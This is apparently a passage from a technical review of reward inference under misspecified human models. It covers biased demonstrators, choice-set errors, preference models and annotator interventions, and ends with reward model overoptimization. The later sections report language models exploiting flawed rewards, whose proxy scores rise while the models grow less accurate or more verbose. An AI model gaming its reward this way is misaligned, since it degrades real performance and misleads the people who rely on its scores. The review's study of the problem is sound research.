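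When the learner knew the bias, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. The learner did best with fairly strong optimism. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, so this shows that biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour, but not that people's actual biases usually make it so.

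A bias can help an observer infer rewards, as in a small grid with a hole and two prizes. A rational person always detours around the hole to a prize worth 4, whether the other prize is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the other prize if it is worth 1, so their behaviour reveals its value. The best policy in the original grid is the same for both values, so knowing the value matters only if the environment changes.

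Of their tests, only the driving task measures return. A simulated driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and plans three, five or seven steps ahead. The learner is given this number. One inference method computes probabilities for four candidate rewards, and its log loss is 1.386 before it sees any data. Another produces a single estimate of the reward weights, which is scored by its cosine similarity to the true weights, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction. Return is normalized so that 1 matches the best trajectory and 0 matches driving straight ahead at constant speed.

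| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers with a horizon of seven behaved almost the same under all four rewards, so the learner could infer almost nothing about which reward they had. With shorter horizons, drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. Again, the weights with the lowest reward error didn't give the lowest regret, and weights with a cosine similarity of only 0.35 lost about 14 percent of the return. These estimates are probably too favorable, because the researchers started the search for the weights at their true values.

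### The cost of a wrong default

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias. In the random environments and the driving task, this raised the log loss far more than the differences between the biases did. In some cases the learner did worse than if it had ignored the data.

A learner can infer the wrong rewards from a short-sighted person's choices. Suppose a prize of 1 is three steps away and a prize of 4 is six steps away. Someone who looks only four steps ahead takes the nearer prize without considering the other. A Boltzmann learner assumes they considered both, so it infers that the far prize is worth little more than the near one, and perhaps less. If both prizes are later the same distance away, the learner may choose the smaller one and get 3 less than it could have.

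Chan and colleagues' suggestion that skipping inference can be better than using the wrong model doesn't follow for regret, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. Suppose a learner gives the true reward a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten, and 10⁻²⁰ in the tenth. Its average log loss is 4.6, worse than the 4.16 for ignoring the data, but it identifies the right reward 90 percent of the time.

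A rough model of the bias was often enough for the learner to do better than the Boltzmann default. It usually did so when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and it also did so when it confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed horizon. With 64 candidate rewards, a wrong discount was much less harmful than Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorem allows.

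Some of the damage may have come from the choice of β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured normalized regret in grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards and five pieces of feedback. It compared a default of β = 1 with a value fitted to 20 earlier responses for which the learner knew the reward. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted value led to much less regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. Fitting β also helped when the person had systematic biases that no value of β describes exactly.

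Overestimating β was much worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward, a learner that assumes β = 1 assigns this choice a probability of 27 percent. A learner that assumes β = 10 assigns it 0.005 percent, so a single mistake can make it nearly rule out the true reward. A wrong β did more than rescale the reward here because the learner had little data and a fixed list of rewards to choose from.

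*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reports a similar asymmetry in expected regret. It considers people who may choose deliberately between kinds of feedback, such as giving a demonstration or switching the robot off. Regret was high when the learner inferred meaning from that choice but the person had intended none.

A deliberately wrong model can even reduce regret. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with few demonstrations from an optimal person. If the learner infers the reward and plans with a discount factor lower than the true one, fewer policies can be optimal, so it is less likely to overfit, but it also neglects the future. Their bound on regret adds these two effects, and their experiments on four tasks suggest that an intermediate discount factor often works best. The bound is too loose to use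 for choosing that discount factor. For example, if the true discount factor is 0.99 and the learner uses 0.9, the term for neglecting the future alone allows a regret of 90 out of a possible 100.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they don't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

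The researchers sorted these mistakes by whether the learner's list of options is too short, too long or a mixture, and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list. They simulated 24 cases of each class in four grid worlds with lava, a goal and a penalty for every step. The person always gave the best demonstration available to them.

They measure regret as the true return the learner would have achieved with the correct list minus its true return with the wrong one, rather than comparing it with the best possible policy. Regret is negative when the mistake helped.

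| Class | Learner's list of options | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too short | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Too long | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Too long | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list usually didn't change the policy enough to matter. Classes A1 and A2 are mirror images because swapping the two lists turns one into the other. The person gives the same demonstration in both, so the swap reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if each mistake is as likely as its mirror image. The proof doesn't apply if the engineer's lists are usually too short.

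Assuming that the person had more options than they did can help the learner if their real options included the best one. The learner wrongly counts the extra options as rejected, but the person would have rejected them anyway, so its conclusion is still correct.

Class B3 can be catastrophic. In one example, the person can show only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list includes this route but not the worse one, and every other route on the list is shorter and crosses less lava. The learner therefore infers that the person likes lava and long routes, when the person actually dislikes both. The largest regret in this class was 24.7, half of the class's total, so the mean of 2.06 is a poor guide to how often such failures happen.

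In another experiment, the person has a realistic bias and considers only routes that end at the goal. The best route in this grid avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person instead demonstrates a long route through lava, and the learner's regret is 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend giving the learner a long list of options the person could have chosen, but Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a short one in *I Know What You Meant* (2020). In their example, someone with limited control of a robot arm tries to carry coffee upright but spills most of it. If the robot thinks this person could have held the cup level, it will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a perfectly rational person, in the worst case a list that is too long makes the robot certain of a wrong reward, while one that is too short teaches it nothing.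 Their theorems are about the robot's beliefs and do not cover regret.

The two recommendations fit different situations. A long list is safer if the person could have shown the best behaviour, as in class A2, but dangerous if they couldn't, as with the coffee. An engineer therefore needs to know what the person was able to do, which is harder to find out than what they did.

### A human model that gradually improves

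Hong and colleagues tested whether reward error falls steadily as the human model gets better. In their grid worlds, a goal is worth 3, a closer waypoint is worth 1, and moves go astray 30 percent of the time. The learner is given the whole reward except the value of the goal, which it picks from 64 values between 1 and 4. It models the person as noisily optimal, but the simulated person either underestimates the risk of going astray or discounts the future too steeply. The researchers calculated how often the person would visit each state, so the results have no sampling error.

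They ran similar tests in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The only unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. In both environments, the reward error rose smoothly with the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, and less than proportionally. (The half-trained players didn't improve while the learner watched them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a demonstrator's policy stays fixed.)

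In the test closest to real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the imitating policy as the true person. The learner's model of that person followed the imitating policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α increased, the reward error fell without sudden jumps.

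This is encouraging, but a mixture is an unusually safe way for a model to improve. It gives every action at least α times its true probability, so its divergence from the person cannot exceed log(1/α), which is 0.69 when α is a half and 0 when α is 1. Correcting misconceptions about people one at a time carries no such guarantee.

All of these experiments measured the squared error in a single reward parameter. Regret could change more abruptly. Suppose the waypoint is worth 1 and the goal is worth 3, but heading for the goal succeeds only half the time and otherwise ends in lava, which is worth 0. Heading for the goal is then worth 1.5 on average, so it is the better choice. A learner that infers a goal value of 2.1 still heads for the goal and has no regret. One that infers 1.9 chooses the waypoint and loses a third of the available return.

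The smooth results are therefore not evidence against the worst-case theorems. Skalse and Abate's result about discounting relies on rewards like that of a large loan, which a short-sighted person neither seeks nor avoids. A learner that can adjust only the value of one goal can't represent such a reward or infer that the person wants to avoid the goal. The experiments support the narrower claim that ordinary biases do limited damage when an engineer already knows almost everything about the reward.

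With a less restricted reward, a wrong discount can be hard to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies several people who share one reward but plan over different horizons. If the learner assumes the wrong discounts, sometimes no reward reproduces everyone's behaviour, which reveals the mistake. Otherwise, exactly one reward reproduces it, up to a constant, and that reward may not be the true one.

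### Larger reward functions

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) gave the learner much more freedom in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. It could assign any reward to each square of a 14-by-14 grid, though only seven squares had a nonzero true reward. They planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured the true return as a percentage of the maximum. The results below are for a learner with an exact planner, designed for a demonstrator without biases or noise.

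| Demonstrator | Without noise | With Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 98% | 9% |
| Hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee temptation | 96% | 48% |
| Hyperbolic discounter who foresees temptation | 97% | 48% |
| Short-sighted | 88% | 83% |
| Overconfident about where moves lead | 98% | 9% |
| Underconfident about where moves lead | 99% | 92% |

Systematic biases alone reduced the return by at most about 12 percent. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well in this task as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because the learner can then go there and stay. Random mistakes that the learner didn't expect were far more damaging. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorem that the model of a perfectly optimal person tolerates no error. When the learner instead assumed Boltzmann noise and used an approximate neural-network planner, it achieved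 between 71 and 91 percent with all twelve demonstrators.

These results are the best evidence here that common biases need not cause much regret, even when the reward has many free parameters. But they are averages over random grids, and the rewards depend only on the current square. Such rewards can't express most potential shaping, which the discount theorem relies on.

Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the bias itself. Training on 7,000 examples with known rewards raised the average to 90 percent, compared with 80 percent for the Boltzmann assumption. When the learner had to infer both the rewards and the planning method from scratch, it achieved under 3 percent. But for an unbiased demonstrator, this same learner predicted 72 percent of actions in new grids with the walls moved, more than any other method tested. The exact planner achieved 98 percent of the return but predicted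 only 26 percent of actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. Predicting behaviour in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward is correct if the learner also had to infer the human model from scratch.

*Supervised Reward Inference* reran this benchmark 30 times with a network that maps behaviour directly to rewards, and came close to the maximum return for every demonstrator. The same approach worked on simulated robot arms. In one test, the demonstrator circled a mirror image of the target and never went to the target. The trained policy covered 93 percent of the distance to the target on average, compared with 96 percent for a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained with standard imitation methods ended up further from the target than they started. But the network needed examples from 1,280 tasks with known rewards, and the demonstrators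 had to behave the same way in training and in use.

In a harder task, picking up an object and moving it, small reward errors caused large losses. The true reward combined a large bonus for success with smaller rewards for grasping the object. Because the network was trained to minimize mean squared error, it fitted the bonus well but the grasping rewards poorly, so the resulting policies often failed to grasp the object. The researchers had to change the mix of training examples to fix this.

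With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each, policies trained on the inferred reward moved the object about 2 percent of the way to its target. A network that predicted the right actions directly, from the same number of labels, moved it 70 percent of the way. The researchers say the gap arose because the policies exploited small flaws in the learned reward, whereas a small error in a predicted action usually does little harm.

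## Studies of how people give preferences

Simulated annotators follow whatever rule the experimenter programs, so researchers need real judgments to find out which rule people follow. They also need a known reward to measure the policies learned from those judgments. They can get both by teaching people the scoring rules of a game and asking them to compare short pieces of play. They then check how well each human model predicts the answers, infer a reward from the answers alone, and score the resulting policy by the game's rules. The method works only if participants adopt the game's score as their own goal.

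### Summed reward and shortfall

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared the standard model, in which people judge segments of behaviour by total reward, with the model in which they judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. The paper calls this shortfall "regret", but it describes a segment that someone is judging, not a trained policy. When moves have predictable results,

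shortfall = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of acting optimally from a state onwards.

In one of the paper's examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first segment has more reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50, and both end the game. Ordinary road costs 1 dollar per step and brick road costs 2. A coin cancels 1 dollar of the cost each time the van enters its square.

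Suppose the van is ten steps from the destination on ordinary road, so V* is 50 − 9 = 41. In one segment it drives three steps towards the destination, for a summed reward of −3 and no shortfall. In another it moves back onto a coin, off it and onto it again. The summed reward is −1, but the van ends eleven steps away, where V* is 40, so the shortfall is 41 − (−1 + 40) = 2. The standard model predicts that 88 percent of people prefer the coin segment, while the shortfall model predicts that 88 percent prefer the segment that drives on.

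Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They removed 58 for poor answers to a quiz about the game and 35 more for preferring a crash into a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. With the true reward and a fitted scale, the shortfall model had an average log loss of 0.57 on fresh answers, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 percent for the recorded answer.

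The shortfall model fits better, but it is far from a complete account of these answers. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because participants could answer "same", and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on those answers. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the difference in fit might be smaller for ordinary pairs.

A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs whose summed rewards differed by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

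### Whether the better model gives better policies

Knox and colleagues split the preferences into training sets of various sizes and used both models to infer a reward from each set. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is moving at random and 1 is optimal, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the shortfall model's were nearly always slightly better. With 18 to 90 preferences, the shortfall model produced near-optimal policies more often.

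In this game, the standard human model, though worse, caused little regret once there was enough data. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help that model, including segments that ended early. Without that batch, its policies did worse than moving at random. As with the corridor robot, an unknown constant in the learned reward can make the van avoid finishing.

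This problem would remain even if people judged by summed reward. In 100 random versions of the game, Knox and colleagues trained each model on preferences simulated from that model, so each learner had the right model of its annotator. The shortfall model still gave near-optimal policies more often at every data size.

One of their proofs uses a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins *w*. An annotator who judges summed reward without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether *w* is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average when *w* is 9 and 0.5 when *w* is 11, so these preferences can't show whether to take it. An annotator who judges shortfall prefers the better action whatever its outcome, so shortfall preferences do show whether to take the gamble. The better policies in the human study may therefore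 come partly from this extra information, and not only from a closer fit to people.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The shortfall model assumes that people imagine perfect play after each segment ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues propose that people instead imagine what this particular agent would do. Let π_b be the policy that the annotator expects the agent to follow after training. Its advantage, A_b(s, a), is the value of taking action a and then following π_b, minus the value of following π_b from the start. In the belief-based model,

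P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(α × [Σ₁ γᵗA_b − Σ₂ γᵗA_b]),

where σ is the logistic function, α sets how consistent the annotator is, and each sum runs over one segment's steps. If the annotator expects perfect play, this is the shortfall model with discounting.

Their main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but a driver who sometimes swerves should take the long one, even if the annotator has just watched a flawless drive along the cliff.

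Suppose a trip on the cliff road is worth 10 without a crash and −100 with one, and the long road is worth 6. The cliff road is then better only if the chance of a crash is below 3.6 percent. An annotator who expects a 1 percent chance values the cliff road at 8.9 and prefers it. If the trained car crashes there 10 percent of the time, the cliff road is worth −1, and following the annotator's preference loses 7 compared with taking the long road.

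Dandekar and colleagues offer a bound on this loss. If the annotator's value for one action in one state differs by d from the value under an ideal belief, the trained policy's return is at most

d / (1 − γ)

below the best attainable. In the cliff example, d is 9.9, and for a single decision that is also the bound. The argument is that the disagreement can change the agent's choice only in that state, each visit then costs at most d, and the discounted number of visits is at most 1/(1 − γ).

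The theorem assumes that annotators compare single steps and never make random errors. It also assumes that the agent can choose separately in every state and ends up obeying every preference. The benchmark is the best policy that any labelling of the same pairs could have produced. That policy may be poor, so the bound doesn't limit policy regret relative to the truly best policy.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the ideal belief accurately forecasts the best trained policy, but the paper's definition requires only that the belief lead to the best labels. Suppose a risky road leads to a junction where the correct turn is worth 10 and the wrong turn is worth 0, while a safe road is worth 5. The trained car will always turn correctly. An annotator who expects it to do so 50.1 percent of the time prefers the risky road, so this belief counts as ideal. An annotator who expects 49.9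 percent prefers the safe road, which causes a loss of 5. Their values for the risky road differ by only 0.02, so with a discount of 0.9 the theorem would allow a loss of at most 0.2. The bound does hold if d measures the distance from an accurate forecast.

When there are several disagreements, the paper's bound uses only the largest one, but a safe version needs a factor of 2, as the basic guarantee for reward errors does.

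These assumptions exclude agents that can't carry out their own plans, so Dandekar and colleagues studied such agents in a simulation. The agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid to a goal worth 200, past two cliff squares worth −200. It sometimes moves at random, and the simulated annotators may assume the wrong rate of random moves. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random moves the annotator assumes | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
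|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent with 10 percent random moves, annotators who assumed a flawless agent did better than those who knew the truth. Assuming a flawless agent was also the safest guess overall. It came within 1.1 of the best belief for every agent, while each of the other beliefs fell at least 4.4 short for some agent. These results give only weak support for telling annotators about every flaw, at least in this grid.

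### A test with real annotators

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about ability affect real preferences. They showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car driving safely and overtaking, and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster option and a more cautious one, such as overtaking a slow car or staying behind it.

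Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of these to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, a measure of effect size, was 0.31, which the paper calls a small effect. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes prefers more cautious driving about 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.23 for the crash video and 0.85 for the safe one).

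The study is reasonable evidence that a video can shift preferences, but weaker evidence of why. Participants who saw the crashes described the car's skills less favourably, but watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. Selecting answers by confidence could also distort the comparison if the videos affected confidence.

Nobody trained a policy on these preferences, and the car's ability after training was unknown, so we can't tell which group gave the better feedback. The participants also saw each drive in full and had to guess what the car would do next, which is a different problem from that of annotators who see only part of what happened.

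### Changing people to fit the model

Researchers usually try to reduce human-model error by finding a better model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to make people behave as the model assumes. They used three kinds of intervention, all in the delivery game except where the table notes otherwise.

The first method shows each segment's summed reward or shortfall beside it. It is only a proof of concept because it requires the true reward. The second teaches people to calculate one of these quantities and gives them practice with feedback. The third changes only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

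The table shows how often people's answers matched the target rule and whether policies trained with the target model were near-optimal more often than policies trained on the control group's answers.

| Intervention | Target model | People per group | Match, control | Match, intervention | Near-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Summed reward | About 40 | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
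| Display the quantity | Shortfall | About 40 | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
| Training | Shortfall | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Shortfall | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
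| New question | Shortfall | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |
| New question, random moves | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | More often |
| New question, random moves | Shortfall | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In the control groups, which received no intervention, shortfall predicted people's answers better than summed reward in every version of the game where both rules were tested. This supports the earlier finding about fit.

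Displaying the quantity and training people in the same game clearly improved the fit. Training for shortfall didn't carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason, since these participants found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at calculating shortfall than the other group did at calculating summed reward.

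Changing the question had smaller effects, and in the original game only the question about immediate outcomes produced a significant shift. In the last experiment, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers added a third model, change in expected return, which includes the effect of that luck. A question meant to encourage answers that fit this model ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead moved answers significantly towards the shortfall model.

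Training people to judge summed reward reduced human-model error, raising the match between their preferences and the summed-reward model by 22 percentage points. However, the learned policies were near-optimal less often. The researchers attribute this to the unknown constant, because they had chosen most segments at random and too few ended early for the learner to determine it. When they added 50 artificial comparisons with segments that reached the destination early, learning with the summed-reward model improved for every group.

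In the new game, by contrast, training people to judge shortfall left the match unchanged, but the policies were near-optimal more often. The summed-reward model also learned good rewards from people trained this way, possibly because it had learned the advantage function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* found that this function can often serve as a reward.

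The researchers compared curves to get the policy results and did not run significance tests. The tests of fit treat hundreds of answers as separate observations, even though the answers in most groups came from only nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could account for the smaller effects. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people who took part in the first experiment on wording, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

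### Whether training changes what people express

One objection to these interventions is that they may change which preferences people express, not just how clearly they express them. Participants who had learned to judge by summed reward rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for shortfall. Some evidently gave answers they didn't personally endorse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they want to change how people turn their reward into answers, not the reward itself. On this view, an annotator who reports which path has the higher score so far is giving a measurement, which can be useful even if the annotator would rather take the other path, provided that the learning algorithm interprets it as an answer to that question. They also cite evidence that people already change their answers when they know they are training an AI, so an ordinary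 interface isn't neutral either.

Two facts count against the related worry that the interventions merely taught people the reward better. The analysis included only people who had passed a test on the rules. Also, in the main experiments, each group's answers fitted its own target model best. If one group had simply understood the reward better, its answers should have fitted both models best.

That answers the narrower worry well, but it doesn't settle the original objection, because the researchers set the reward in dollars and could treat it as fixed. Outside a game, people may not have a complete set of values for an interface to leave unchanged. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of research in which people form preferences while answering and the wording of a question affects the result. They accept that many comparisons, such as those between a clearly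 good answer and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences. They are mainly concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden judgments.

In one analysis of existing feedback data, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer's choice of whose answers to keep can therefore change what the reward model learns to classify as harmful, though this result doesn't show which verdict was right.

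Consistency checks can't settle the objection either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass such checks while measuring the wrong thing. Training could cause the same problem by teaching everyone to consistently apply a rule that leaves out something they care about.

### Regret when nobody has set the reward

None of these studies measures policy regret for people pursuing their own goals. The delivery games have policy scores because the experimenters wrote the rules. The driving study used people's own judgments about safety and speed, but had no true reward to compare them with and no trained policy to score.

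It is also unclear how far the results extend to chat assistants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training treats each answer as a single step, and that the differences between these preference models largely disappear in that case. They expect their methods to matter more for long tasks. But nobody can calculate the best achievable outcome of a long conversation, as the experimenters could for the van's task, and annotators may misjudge what the assistant will do next.

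Suppose a developer treats each answer as a separate one-step problem and trains annotators of medical advice to judge only immediate outcomes. The annotators may come to prefer reassuring answers over ones that send the patient for an unpleasant but useful test. Their comparisons could become more consistent and fit the assumed model of the human better, and the reward model could predict their new comparisons more accurately. To find the regret, the developer would need to know how the patients fared and how much the patients valued those outcomes, which the comparisons don't record.

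## Language models trained on human feedback

Nobody can write down the true reward for a chat assistant, so experiments on language models need a substitute. One option is to use a stronger reward model, often called a gold reward model, to label the comparisons in place of human annotators and later score the trained policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the reward model they are testing, because real preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The other option is to use a task with a checkable answer.

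Both substitutes leave out most of the human-model error. A gold model produces every label from one consistent reward, so these experiments test what happens when a smaller network fits good labels imperfectly. If the gold model has learned a human mistake, such as a preference for confident wrong answers, the mistake won't show up in the gold score.

### A score that rises and then falls

Most later experiments build on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. The researchers fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these labels, then optimized a language model against each one using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest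 inferred reward.

As optimization continued, the inferred reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n gain would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and return to zero when d is 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

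Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

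Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues make this argument formally and conclude that their reward models had other kinds of errors, such as ones that grow as the policy produces less familiar answers.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found the same pattern in DPO and similar training methods (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization in these methods can begin before training has gone through the data once.

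*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports results for rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. On difficult medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72 percent.

Tasks with checkable answers give stronger evidence, because the results can be measured without another reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Its reward rose to about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training on an imperfect reward for legal reasoning produced longer answers with more citations and jargon. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered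 correctly, and improved on only 4.

The legal model's accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, at a logged KL divergence of only 0.007. If that divergence were measured over whole answers, accuracy could have moved at most about 6 percentage points from its starting value. The figure is therefore probably an average per token, although chance may explain part of the drop because the test had only 84 questions. KL divergences from different papers aren't always comparable, since some may be measured per token and others over whole answers.

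*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model on new labels as the policy changed tended to reduce overoptimization with each round, though the gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

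*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews work on best-of-n and similar methods in which the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Which pattern occurs depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong and whether training moves towards those answers.

### Which answers gain probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out where training moves the policy. They study policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly make small changes that raise the average inferred reward. The model gives each answer y a number called a logit, and the answer's probability π(y) is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In the simplest case, where changing one answer's logit doesn't affect any other's,

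rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × (r̂(y) − average r̂),

where r̂ is the inferred reward and the average is over the policy's current answers. Training therefore raises the logits of answers with above-average rewards, and it does so faster for answers the policy already gives often.

This leads Shang and colleagues to divide reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Usual effect |
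|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful, because training may settle on the bad answer |
| A bad answer that is initially likelier than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful, because training slows down near the bad answer |
| An answer's reward is wrong but below the starting policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives has the wrong reward | Benign |
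| A mediocre answer that is initially likelier than the best one gets a low reward | Beneficial, because training reaches the best answer sooner |

Overrating the one-in-a-million action C was disastrous in the three-action problem, but that result assumed complete optimization, so it doesn't contradict the fourth row. If the starting policy takes A and B half the time each, C would take roughly a billion times as long to overtake A as A would take to reach 98 percent, and real training would stop long before then.

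This protection has limits. The theorem behind it applies only if the answer's starting probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Answers in a neural network also share parameters, so rewarding common answers can make similar rare ones more likely. Many errors involve common answers to begin with. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A chat assistant probably produces such responses often enough for training to reinforce them.

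The most surprising kind of reward error is one that helps training. Suppose the starting policy gives the best answer 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent and a bad one 69 percent, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training on the true reward raises the mediocre answer's logit 26 times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and gets stuck there. If the inferred reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average, and training moves straight towards it. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.46, which is large for an error that helps.

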